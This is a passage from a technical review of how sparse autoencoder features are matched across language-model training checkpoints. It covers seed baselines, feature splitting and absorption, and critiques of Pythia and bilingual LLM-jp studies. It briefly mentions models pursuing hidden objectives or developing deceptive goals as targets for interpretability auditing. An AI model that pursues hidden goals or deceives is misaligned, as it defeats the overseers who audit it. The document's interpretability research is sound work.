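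Massive activations also inflate the usual measure of reconstruction quality. If the first component holds a fraction $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is about $1/(1 - w_1)$ times the unexplained fraction of the total. For Pythia-160M this factor is 15, so an SAE that explains 99% of the total variance could leave 15% of the remaining variance unexplained. The most extreme case was Qwen-2.5-7B, where SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

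Delisle and Tan solve this by removing the first component before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top latents with a counterpart from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For a crosscoder, one would presumably have to find and remove the component separately at each checkpoint, since its direction may change during training. Excluding the first position of each text is simpler but less reliable. It reduced the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

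## When matches and missing matches come from the dictionary

Even without massive activations, two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different latents. This is the main objection to feature matching, because a latent can lack a counterpart at a later checkpoint even if the network hasn't changed.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured this disagreement with SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, differing only in their random initialization. They paired latents one-to-one by direction, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 each time. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their latents. Two SAEs with about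 33,000 latents each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42%.

Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a language model given only that description predicted with 87% accuracy which texts activated it. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.10 with it and fired on word fragments. If the two SAEs had come from two checkpoints, matching would have classified the citation feature as lost.

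Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of recurring in each other SAE, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. So some latents recur in almost every SAE and others in almost none.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They also paired latents one-to-one by decoder direction, but reported the average cosine similarity of all pairs. The average was 0.82 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and 0.79 for those on Gemma 2 2B, so they argue that well-chosen settings can make dictionaries consistent.

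They support this with a theorem. Suppose an SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly with $k$ active latents, and no two different lists of $k$ strengths produce the same activation. Then any other SAE that meets these conditions has the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its latents. But the theorem relies on a suitable set of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ examples for $m$ latents, or about $10^{133}$ examples for 16,384 latents with 20 active. Real SAEs also don't reconstruct activations perfectly, and Song and colleagues treat their scores on language models as empirical evidence rather than a guarantee.

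### Why the figures differ so much

Other studies disagree even more widely. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) found that 64% of the latents in an SAE on Pythia-70M recurred in both of two other SAEs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2 and found that the average latent recurred in about 75% of the other 95. But *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) found that ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M shared less than 2% of their live latents.

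| Study | Model | Latents per SAE | What counts as agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Encoder and decoder pairings agree, both cosines above 0.7 | 30% |
| The same | Pythia-160M | 33,000 | The same | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average cosine of paired decoder directions | 0.82 |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | Best decoder match of at least 0.7 in both other SAEs | 64% |
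| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Best decoder match of at least 0.7, averaged over 95 SAEs | 75% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M | 16,384 | Same rule as Paulo and Belrose, live latents only | under 2% |

Some of the spread comes from how agreement is measured. An average cosine of 0.80 could mean every pair scores 0.80, or 60% of pairs match perfectly and the rest score 0.50. At a threshold of 0.7, the SAEs would share 100% of their latents in the first case and 60% in the second. In the SAEs that Song and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, about 83% of pairs scored above 0.58, so these dictionaries probably did agree more than those of Paulo and Belrose. Song and colleagues also chose the settings with the highest consistency for each type of SAE.

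The choice between best match and one-to-one matching matters much less here. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both and got nearly identical sets of matched latents.

SAEs with wider dictionaries agree less with each other. Song and colleagues investigated why, using artificial data whose true features they knew. When an SAE had 160 latents for 80 features, its latents had an average cosine of 0.95 with the true features but only 0.77 with the latents of another SAE, because several latents could represent the same feature about equally well. With 80 latents for 800 features, each SAE could represent only some of the features, and the agreement between SAEs fell to 0.60. SAEs on language models probably resemble the second case, since a model likely has more features than any SAE has latents.

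The share of latents that recur also depends on the number of active latents, $k$. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents recurred with $k = 64$ and 56% with $k = 128$, but only 3% with $k = 256$. With $k = 256$, most latents were dead, and only about 16% of the live ones recurred. The layer has 512 neurons, so an SAE with 256 active latents is hardly sparse, and many different dictionaries may reconstruct the layer's activations equally well.

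The evidence conflicts on which sparsity rule makes SAEs more stable. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs on GPT-2, even at the same sparsity. Song and colleagues found the reverse on Pythia-160M, where average agreement was 0.82 for TopK SAEs and 0.47 for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. Their ReLU SAEs had many rarely active latents, which lowered the average. Delisle and Tan's experiments suggest that massive activations also matter, so it isn't safe to assume that either rule is more stable in general.

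Differences in training recipe can outweigh all of this. Jedryszek and Crook used the same layer of Pythia-70M as Lim and colleagues and similar values of $k$. Even when they compared decoder directions alone, fewer than 10% of live latents had a match, so their stricter matching rule doesn't explain why they found fewer matches than Lim and colleagues. Their dictionaries were twice as wide, but other settings also differed.

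### How much training data a dictionary needs

Longer training makes dictionaries agree more. Lim and colleagues compared SAEs at six points between 50 million and 1 billion training tokens. Among live latents that recurred in both other SAEs or in neither, the share that recurred in both rose from 15% to 76%. If researchers train an SAE only briefly on each of many checkpoints, undertrained dictionaries could account for most of the features that seem to appear or disappear.

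Good reconstruction doesn't rule this out. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Even the SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference when its output replaced the activations, but the latents were often very different from the reference's. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B. "Same partner" means that the encoder and decoder pairings agree, and "shared" also requires both cosines to exceed 0.7.

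| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

Having the same partner is weak evidence on its own. In one such pair, the latent from the small SAE fired on the word "average" and its partner fired on mathematical formatting.

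These figures may also be too high because the SAEs may have shared a starting point. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had independent random starts. The matches that Balagansky and colleagues found between layers with SAE Match probably depended on a shared starting point too, since the team that released the Gemma SAEs told Paulo and Belrose that all of them started from the same seed.

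### Which latents fail to recur

Unstable latents tend to fire less often and be less important. Gerasimov and colleagues compared stable latents, which recurred in at least 95% of their other SAEs, with unstable ones, which recurred in at most 5%. The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of text positions on average, and the stable ones on 0.44%. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents more often mentioned word fragments, while stable latents more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles.

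To compare the importance of stable and unstable latents, the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which roughly compensated for the unstable ones firing less often. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions. A count of unmatched latents can therefore overstate how much two dictionaries differ. However, average prediction error is a poor guide to a rare behaviour.

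Rare features are also the most likely to produce false alarms. In one pair of TopK SAEs from Song and colleagues, the average cosine similarity between matched latents was 0.96 for the most frequently active ones and 0.51 for the rarest.

Many unstable latents seem to be different descriptions of the same part of the activation space. Suppose two dictionaries cover the same plane, one with arrows at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and the other with arrows at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each arrow is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, so the best cosine is 0.5 and none match at a threshold of 0.7.

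Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in their GPT-2 SAEs. The subspace that best captured the unstable latents of one SAE captured those of another nearly as well. But the subspace is fairly large. The unstable latents effectively occupied about 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones.

### Splitting and absorption

Dictionaries can also differ through feature splitting, where one dictionary has several specific latents and another has a single general one. For example, one SAE might have a latent for numbers, and another might have separate latents for years, prices, times, scores and page numbers.

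Suppose the general latent fires on a fraction $p$ of inputs, and the other dictionary splits it into $s$ latents that each fire on $p/s$ of inputs and never fire together. If every latent is either on or off, the correlation between the general latent and each specific one is

$$r = \frac{\frac{p}{s}(1-p)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,\frac{p}{s}\left(1-\frac{p}{s}\right)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{s-p}} .$$

If a latent that fires on 5% of inputs splits into five that each fire on 1%, the correlation between the original and each new latent is about 0.44. Matching with a threshold of 0.5 then yields one lost feature and five new ones, although nothing in the network has changed. If 50 out of 1,000 latents split this way, there will be 50 false losses and 250 false births.

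When a latent splits in two, each half correlates with the old latent at about 0.70, so both pairs pass the threshold. One-to-one matching can accept only one pair, so it labels one half as the surviving feature and the other as new. The choice is arbitrary because the two correlations are equal. Matching each late latent to its best early match would instead link both halves to the old latent.

In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some inputs where it should because a more specific latent fires instead. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a latent for words starting with L that may not fire on "lion" because another latent represents that word. Sparsity encourages absorption. Let $g$ be the direction for "starts with L" and $h$ the direction for everything else about "lion". Two latents can reconstruct $g + h$, but a single latent with the direction $g + h$ can also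 reconstruct it and leaves room for another active latent.

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting. If a general latent fired on 5% of inputs and more specific latents take one fifth of those inputs from it, its new profile still has a correlation of 0.89 with its old one, so it counts as kept. But it may no longer fire on "lion", and someone who looks only at that latent might wrongly conclude that the network no longer recognises the word's first letter.

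Absorption can also create false matches between directions. If $g$ and $h$ are perpendicular and equally long, $g + h$ has a cosine of 0.71 with $g$, just above the usual threshold, so the "lion" latent could be wrongly matched to "starts with L". Such errors appear to be uncommon in the SAEs of Lim and colleagues. When they checked stable latents against the text, the activation profiles of matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.90, while each latent's second-best match had a median correlation of at most 0.03.

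Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason SAEs disagree. Longer training increases absorption, but it also increases agreement between SAEs. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, although the standard test may not work well on the feedforward layers they used.

These problems occur even when the underlying features are clean and well defined. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 known feature directions. They arranged most of the features in hierarchies, where a specific feature can be present only if its more general parent is. No type of SAE they tested recovered the features perfectly, and one type improved its reconstructions by using the overlap between directions instead of learning the true features.

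### Correcting for the seed baseline

The most direct remedy is to train at least two SAEs with different random starts at each checkpoint and match them with each other. Their match rate, the seed baseline, is roughly the rate one would see between checkpoints if the network had not changed. The comparison is fair only if the baseline SAEs have the same width, sparsity and training data as the SAEs compared across checkpoints, and are matched using the same rule and probe set. The SAEs compared across checkpoints should also have different random starts, as the baseline SAEs do.

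As an illustration, suppose 70% of early latents have a match in a second SAE trained on the early checkpoint, and 60% have a match in an SAE trained on the late one. If a feature survives with probability $S$ and the late SAE finds a surviving feature with probability 0.70, then

$$0.60 = 0.70 \times S, \qquad S = \frac{0.60}{0.70} \approx 0.86 .$$

So about 86% of the features survived, rather than the 60% that matching alone would suggest.

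The calculation assumes that the two kinds of failure are independent, so that features an SAE tends to miss are as likely as others to disappear from the network. This is doubtful because unstable latents tend to be rare and specific. In the extreme case, 70% of latents recur every time and 30% never do. The 60% that matched must all belong to the stable group, and 86% is the survival rate of that group alone. The unstable 30% might all have survived or all have disappeared, so overall survival could be anywhere from 60% to 90%.

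The baseline can also change during training. If it were 50% at the early checkpoint and 80% at the late one, dividing a raw match rate of 60% by the early baseline would give an impossible survival rate of 120%, while dividing by the late baseline would give 75%. Reporting both baselines and the raw match rate lets readers see how much the survival rate depends on the correction.

With more SAEs, one can test individual latents instead of applying a single overall correction. A latent that appears in every early SAE but in none of several late ones is a strong candidate for a lost feature. A latent found by only one early SAE can't support a claim of loss, however many late SAEs lack it. The same test applies to new features, with the early and late SAEs swapped.

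Training several SAEs at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute. Lim and colleagues instead used six statistics of a single SAE, such as how often and how strongly a latent fires, to predict which latents would recur. The best single predictor was how close a latent's decoder direction was to its ten nearest neighbours. Latents with closer neighbours were more likely to recur, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

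Their classifier ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time. It worked almost as well on larger Pythia models, but a classifier fitted to SAEs trained on 50 million tokens was right only 70% of the time on SAEs trained on 1 billion. A classifier fitted at one checkpoint might therefore fail at another.

### Checking individual matches

The seed baseline measures how often matching misses a feature, and shuffled inputs and random SAEs measure how often it finds a match by chance. For matching by direction, randomly rotating one dictionary also tests for chance matches, because it keeps that dictionary's internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the other. When Lim and colleagues did this, no pair passed the 0.7 threshold. Matches are therefore much harder to dismiss as artifacts than missing matches are.

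Detecting a split requires comparing one latent with several. In the numerical example, the five specific latents add up to the old profile, so their sum has a correlation of 1 with it, even though each one alone has only 0.44. In practice, one can predict each unmatched latent from a small, nonnegative combination of latents in the other dictionary. Doing this in both directions catches merges as well as splits. Larger combinations fit better by chance, so the results need to be compared with random combinations of the same size.

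Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tried to reconstruct one SAE's attribution graph from another's, using SAEs trained from six random starts. An attribution graph is a table of how strongly each latent in one layer affects each latent in the next. Matching latents one-to-one reconstructed only 22% of a graph, measured by squared size. Writing each latent as a combination of a few latents from the other SAE raised this to 57%, and random combinations did worse for every pair of SAEs. Only 20% of the decoder directions could be written using a single latent from the other SAE.

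The TopK rule also breaks some connections. Li looked only at the effects between latents that were active in the first SAE. Combinations of latents from the second SAE recovered 85% of the graph when they could use all its latents, but 47% when they could use only its active ones. Most of the difference came from latents just below the TopK cutoff. A zero in an activation profile may therefore mean only that a latent narrowly missed being selected, so the scores from before selection are worth checking too.

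Causal tests show whether the network itself has changed. To test a feature that seems to be new, one can:

1. Remove the latent's contribution at the late checkpoint and record how the outputs change on inputs that activate it.
2. Use linear regression, as with a fixed dictionary, to test whether the early checkpoint's activations predict the latent's activation profile.
3. If the prediction works, remove the corresponding direction at the early checkpoint and compare the effects on the outputs.

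Similar effects suggest that the early network already had and used the feature, but the early SAE missed it. If the prediction works but removing the direction has no effect, the information may have been present before the network began to use it. If the prediction fails despite plenty of examples, the new feature is unlikely to be an artefact of the dictionary. If a general latent has split into specific ones, removing all the specific latents together should have about the same effect as removing the general one.

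### Attempts to stabilise dictionaries

Jedryszek and Crook added a small penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. On Pythia-70M, this raised the share of live latents that recurred across SAEs from under 2% to about 35%. It also killed about 90% of the latents, leaving about 1,700 of 16,384 at $k = 40$. The number of shared latents therefore probably rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, but they did not test an ordinary SAE with 1,700 latents.

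Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and estimated how often each one recurred. They initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 most stable latents and trained it briefly. Its reconstructions were almost as good as those of an ordinary SAE. But the training made some latents less stable, which suggests that less reproducible directions can still help with reconstruction.

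Other methods listed in these papers train several SAEs together and push them towards the same features, or tie latents to examples in the data. These methods need care when comparing checkpoints, because pushing the two checkpoints' SAEs to agree could hide a real change, just as a crosscoder's sparsity penalty can produce a false one. It is safer to stabilise the dictionaries within each checkpoint before comparing them, though keeping only the most stable latents could still remove rare features.

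### Useful without being unique

A common reply to the objection is that a dictionary doesn't need to be unique to be useful. For example, the SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions well despite sharing few latents with the reference. Paulo and Belrose themselves regard SAEs as a practical way to break up the activation space rather than a list of the features a network really uses.

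*PhysSAE* (2026) gives a similar example from networks trained to solve physics equations. SAEs with different random starts had an average matched cosine of only about 0.35, but a measure of the localisation of causal effects was stable across separately trained networks. Because that comparison was between networks, it doesn't directly test whether the measure depends on the SAE's random start.

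This reply holds for claims about what a particular latent does. If removing a latent stops a model from pursuing a hidden objective, that result is still valid when another SAE represents the objective with three latents. The reply also holds for claims about how well a whole dictionary reconstructs activations, and for general trends that researchers have reproduced with several SAEs.

It doesn't protect counts of lost and new features, which depend on how each dictionary divides the space, or claims that a feature is absent. Some researchers hope to list all of a model's features and use the list to verify, for example, that the model will never lie. That would require a complete dictionary, but in Paulo and Belrose's experiment, even eight SAEs together lacked about a third of the latents in a ninth.

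## Language models: features followed through training

The Pythia study by Stecher and colleagues relies mainly on counts of new and lost features, so it is a good test of how much such counts can show. They used Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven checkpoints (steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000). At each checkpoint they trained an independent SAE on each of four layers, for a total of 28 SAEs per model. They matched latents between consecutive checkpoints by their activation profiles, then counted unmatched latents at the later checkpoint as births and those at the earlier one as deaths.

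### Most births come early

Stecher and colleagues report that the number of births per step fell about 40-fold in the first 1% of training and another tenfold over the rest of training. Their published totals, which count a birth once for every text position where the new latent fires, imply an even steeper fall.

| Training steps | Pairs of consecutive checkpoints | Births, Pythia-160M | Births, Pythia-410M |
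|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | 1 | 1,288,000 | 1,414,000 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 | 154,000 | 287,000 |
| 10,000 to 143,000 | 4 | 91,000 | 82,000 |

Dividing by the number of steps exaggerates the drop. If separately trained SAEs disagreed so much that every pair of checkpoints produced the same number of false births, the rate per step would still fall ninefold from the first interval to the second, because the second is nine times as long. But the totals also fall, by a factor of about eight in the smaller model and five in the larger one, so interval length can't explain the whole drop. The first total is high partly because the earlier checkpoint has random weights and so contains little that a trained network's latents could match.

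### The latents that persist

Some latents last through most of training. Stecher and colleagues call a latent persistent if its lineage is stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0, and they found 51 such latents in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M. Of these, 37 in Pythia-160M and 29 in Pythia-410M already existed at step 1,000. About a third were weakly active even at step 0, which fits Ge and colleagues' finding that some crosscoder features exist in the randomly initialized network. Stecher and colleagues conclude that a lasting core of features, the "carrier scaffold", largely forms in the first 1% of training.

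The definition guarantees part of this result. A latent that is stable at four of the six checkpoints must exist by step 40,000. When the researchers required stability at all six, the count for Pythia-160M fell from 51 to 37 and the share present at step 1,000 rose from 73% to 100%. The rise to 100% was guaranteed because step 1,000 is one of the six checkpoints, but the researchers present it as strengthening the case for early commitment.

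The number 51 is also hard to reconcile with the survival figures for the same model. At step 1,000, there were 3,198 active latents. Among the quarter whose firing was most widely spread, 43% had lineages that lasted to the end of training. About 340 lineages from this quarter should therefore run through all six checkpoints, yet only 37 persistent latents do. An appendix note gives two further criteria, that the latent must be "root-level" (its firing pattern contains those of at least ten others) and have a "monotonically sharpening decoder". These criteria might explain the gap, in which case the 51 are a selected subset of the latents that survive.

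Of the quarter of features with the narrowest firing, only 0.6% survived. Stecher and colleagues suggest that training favours broad features because they receive gradient signal in more contexts. But SAEs may just be better at finding broad features again. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents which recur across SAEs trained on identical activations fire more than twice as often as those which don't. A seed baseline at each checkpoint, computed separately for broad and narrow latents, would show how much of the difference comes from the SAEs.

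The core also seems to grow. In Pythia-160M, the share of active latents linked to a persistent latent, directly or through others, rose from 31% at step 1,000 to 64% at the end of training. In Pythia-410M, it rose from 23% to 53%. A link means that a narrower latent in one layer fires largely where a broader latent in an earlier layer fires, but the two needn't be similar in meaning. For example, one persistent latent responds to sentence openers such as "However" and "If", but the latents grouped under it include one for text around slashes and one for hashtags.

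### What happens when the persistent latents are removed

To test whether the network depends on the persistent latents, Stecher and colleagues removed all of them at once, in all four layers, and measured how much the loss rose from its level when the model runs on SAE reconstructions instead of its own activations. They compared this rise with the effect of removing similar numbers of two other kinds of latent. Non-persistent roots have equally inclusive firing patterns but were stable at fewer than four checkpoints. Leaves are latents whose firing patterns contain no other latent's, and the researchers matched them to the persistent latents by layer and firing rate.

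| Latents removed | Rise in loss, Pythia-160M (95% interval) | Rise in loss, Pythia-410M (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent latents | 0.90 nats (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 nats (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent roots | 0.57 nats (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 nats (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 nats (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 nats (0.23 to 0.26) |

A rise of 0.90 nats is large. At a typical position, it lowers the probability the model assigns to the correct next token by a factor of about 2.5. Removing latents one at a time showed no difference between roots, leaves and the latents in between, so the difference appears only when many are removed together.

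In the larger model, persistent latents clearly matter more than non-persistent roots or leaves. In the smaller model, the intervals for persistent latents and non-persistent roots overlap, and Stecher and colleagues give no interval for the difference itself. They also report a roughly 91-fold gap between persistent latents and leaves, but this figure comes from dividing 0.90 by a number that can't be distinguished from zero. In Pythia-410M the ratio is about two.

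A second difficulty is that the leaves were supposed to provide a near-zero baseline, but in Pythia-410M removing them did more damage than removing the non-persistent roots. Position in the hierarchy therefore doesn't predict importance in the same way at both model sizes. One reason may be that the non-persistent roots were chosen by layer and tier but, as far as is reported, not matched for how often or how strongly they fire. Removing the persistent latents could then do more damage than removing these roots partly because it removes more activation.

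Stecher and colleagues used a language model to label the 51 persistent latents of Pythia-160M from the tokens that activated them most, then grouped the latents by label confidence.

| Persistent latents removed | Number | Rise in loss (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels with high or medium confidence | 32 | 0.001 nats (−0.31 to 0.17) |
| Labels with low confidence, or artefacts | 19 | 0.91 nats (0.06 to 2.55) |

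The 32 readable latents cover things like word endings, legal boilerplate and words that introduce a contrast. Removing all 32 together had no measurable effect. The other 19 include latents for the Unicode replacement character, which stands in for text that failed to decode, and for fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. Stecher and colleagues argue that their result holds without these latents, but almost none of it remains in their own figures.

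Massive activations could explain this pattern. In layer 5 of the finished Pythia-160M, the largest single activation was 290, while the whole activation vector had an average length of 17.8. Some of the 19 unreadable latents may look important only because they help to represent this dominant component, as in the SAEs that Delisle and Tan examined. No one has checked this, but retraining the SAEs after removing the component would test it directly.

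### Firing patterns settle before decoder directions

The most important finding for comparing checkpoints is that the activation profiles of persistent latents settle long before their decoder directions do. This holds in both Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

Consecutive checkpoints show the same pattern. From step 1,000 onwards, profiles differed from one checkpoint to the next by about as much as they did between steps 120,000 and 143,000, while the differences in direction kept shrinking until the end. The constant difference in profiles may come mostly from the SAEs, since it would be odd for a network to change as much late in training as it did just after step 1,000.

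Stecher and colleagues then tested whether the later change in direction matters. At the end of training, they replaced each persistent latent's decoder direction with its direction from step 1,000 and changed nothing else. The loss rose by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than when they removed the latents. Any wrong direction would add noise as well as remove the right contribution, so this result doesn't show that the features had changed their role. A control with random directions of the same length would help to interpret the increase in loss.

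Replacing only the encoder weights with those from step 1,000 raised the loss by 0.58 and 0.44 nats. An early SAE is therefore poor at both reading these features in the finished network and writing them back.

Matching by weights between step 1,000 and the end of training would therefore classify nearly all the persistent features as lost and replaced, while matching by profile would find them. The sharp turn that Ge and colleagues saw around step 1,000 supports this without depending on separately trained SAEs.

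Selecting latents for stable profiles made this result more likely. If a "monotonically sharpening decoder" means one whose direction steadily approaches its final value, the selection also favoured latents whose directions settle late. A fairer test would include every latent active at step 1,000.

Stecher and colleagues predict that feature directions will rotate during fine-tuning while firing patterns stay the same, but they didn't test this. If they are right, an auditor who matches features by weights could mistake ordinary drift for many new features.

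### Predicting which latents will last

If firing patterns are mostly settled at step 1,000, they might predict which latents will persist. Stecher and colleagues trained a logistic regression on six properties of each latent at that step. The best predictor was how widely the latent's firing was spread across positions. On held-out latents, the regression's AUC was 0.80 for Pythia-160M and 0.83 for Pythia-410M. An AUC of 0.80 means that the regression ranks a latent that will persist above one that won't in 80% of such pairs.

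That sounds useful until one counts the candidates. Only 37 of the 3,198 active latents at step 1,000 were future persistent ones, or 1.2%.

| Highest-ranked latents examined | Persistent latents found, out of 37 |
|---|---|
| 37 | 4 |
| 74 | 5 |
| 185 | 11 |
| 370 | 17 |

The top 37 latents include about nine times as many persistent ones as a random selection would, but 33 of them do not persist. Examining the top 370 would still miss more than half of the persistent latents. The predictor is good evidence that breadth and persistence are correlated, but it can't identify at step 1,000 which features will last. It may also be detecting latents that SAEs find reliably rather than features that networks keep.

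### What the controls settle

Each SAE was trained for 4,000 steps on batches of 64, or 256,000 activations in total. For Pythia-160M, whose SAEs have 49,152 latents each, that is about five activations per latent. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on nearly 20 times as many activations, and those still differed greatly from a well-trained reference. Profile matching at 0.5 is looser than their criterion, but undertraining is an obvious concern.

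The reconstructions are also poor where Stecher and colleagues report their effect on the model. On their scale, 0 is as bad as replacing a layer's activations with their average. Reconstructions of two layers of Pythia-410M scored 0.58 and 0.33, so the removal experiments started from a model that was already badly impaired.

The first control repeats the analysis with three more random initializations for Pythia-160M and two for Pythia-410M. The number of persistent latents varied by at most 12%, so it is reproducible. Broad early latents made up at least 70% of the persistent latents every time, and the gap between persistent latents and non-persistent roots reappeared in every Pythia-410M repetition. But the control compares only totals, and two SAEs can each yield about 50 persistent latents without yielding the same ones, so the control doesn't supply a seed baseline.

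A second control gave the SAEs more training. In the last of the four layers in Pythia-160M, the number of active latents had fallen from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, although the model's loss continued to improve, and no persistent latents came from this layer. Training this layer's SAE on 1.28 million activations instead of the usual budget gave 38 active latents instead of 37 at the end of training. The SAE's score rose from −0.33 to about 0.01, which is no better than using the average activation.

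This rules out a short training run as the cause of the collapse in that layer, at least up to 1.28 million activations. It doesn't show that more than 500 features died, because the layer's activations had shrunk into far fewer dimensions and an SAE with 32 active latents was unsuited to them. The dead latents therefore reflect the dictionary more than the network. Stecher and colleagues call the budget increase tenfold because they give the usual figure there as 128,000, but by the training settings in their methods it was fivefold. For the other layers, 1.28 million activations would still be far below the budgets at which dictionaries begin to agree.

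Another appendix result limits the central claim. In layer 17 of Pythia-410M, no latent from step 1,000 became persistent, but removing the broad early latents still harmed the model, so broad early latents can evidently be important without lasting.

### Simple features before complex ones

In an earlier project, *Sparse Features Through Time*, Inglis tested whether features could be tracked through training. He trained SAEs on several checkpoints of Pythia-70M during a four-week course project in 2024. He found that he could match features between checkpoints and that simpler features appeared before more complex ones. His longer-term aim was to learn how likely a model is to develop deceptive goals during training. The evidence is preliminary because the project was short and used one very small model, but both findings agree with the later studies.

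In *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) sorted the SAE latents at each checkpoint into types and compared the proportions, rather than matching latents across checkpoints. They studied LLM-jp, a family of Japanese–English models with 150 million to 3.7 billion parameters, and trained an independent SAE for each checkpoint and layer they examined. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, about 400 times as much data as those of Stecher and colleagues.

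A latent counts as English if more than 90% of its strong activations occur in English text, Japanese by the same rule, and mixed otherwise. The researchers also measured whether the tokens that activate a latent are related in meaning:

$$R = 1 - \frac{H_{\mathrm{semantic}}}{H_{\mathrm{token}}} .$$

$H_{\mathrm{token}}$ is the entropy of the activating tokens, which is high when many different tokens activate the latent. $H_{\mathrm{semantic}}$ is the same quantity after grouping tokens with similar embeddings. In the paper's example, half of a latent's activations are on "dog", 40% are on "cat" and 10% are on "hat", so $H_{\mathrm{token}}$ is 0.41. Grouping "dog" with "cat" gives an $H_{\mathrm{semantic}}$ of 0.14, so $R$ is 0.66. A latent that responds to a single token gets an $R$ of 1.

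In the middle layer of the largest model, the proportions went through three stages:

| Training tokens so far | Mixed latents | Relatedness of tokens ($R$) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 400 million | Most | Low | Unrelated fragments in both languages |
| 400 million to 4 billion | Falling sharply | Rising | "give", "gave" and "given" |
| Over 4 billion | Rising again | High | "assign" and its Japanese equivalent |

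The model thus learned the two languages largely separately before forming features that cover both. The share of mixed latents is misleading without $R$ because it is high at the start, when those latents mean nothing in particular, and rises again later, when they represent one idea in two languages. The bilingual stage was strongest in the middle layers and weaker in the 150-million-parameter model.

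The earlier version of the paper, *How LLMs Learn* (Inaba, Inui and colleagues, 2025), instead classified 100 latents by hand at each of six checkpoints of the 1.8-billion-parameter model. Latents for single tokens became common first, and latents for broader concepts increased later. This order matches Inglis's findings and the shift from word pieces to grammatical categories in the crosscoders of Bayazit and colleagues. The studies agree on the general order, but they can't confirm each other's details because they define simplicity differently and the hand labels are few and subjective.

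Comparing proportions has an advantage for tracking trends because it doesn't require matching latents between SAEs, so no assignment rule or threshold can create false births. But proportions can't show whether an English latent became bilingual or whether it disappeared while a new bilingual one formed.

Matching by profile could miss the same development for another reason. Suppose an English latent fires on 1% of the probe set and later fires on the Japanese equivalents as well, 2% in all. The correlation between its old and new profiles is about 0.70, so it counts as kept, and the results don't show that it now also responds to Japanese. If separate English and Japanese latents merge into one, one-to-one matching can keep only one of them, so the results show one surviving feature and one death even though the network has learned to connect the two languages. This could explain how bilingual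 features grow late in training even though most births are early.

Inaba and colleagues also tested whether the bilingual features help the model. They ran text through the finished 3.7-billion-parameter model and took the part of one middle layer's activations that 5,000 bilingual latents contributed. They scaled it by 0.1 and added it to the same layer of the checkpoint at step 10,000, then did the same with English and Japanese latents.

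| Latents added | Perplexity, English | Perplexity, Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.70 | 25.78 |
| English | 18.53 | 25.64 |
| Japanese | 18.65 | 25.33 |
| Bilingual | 18.36 | 25.20 |

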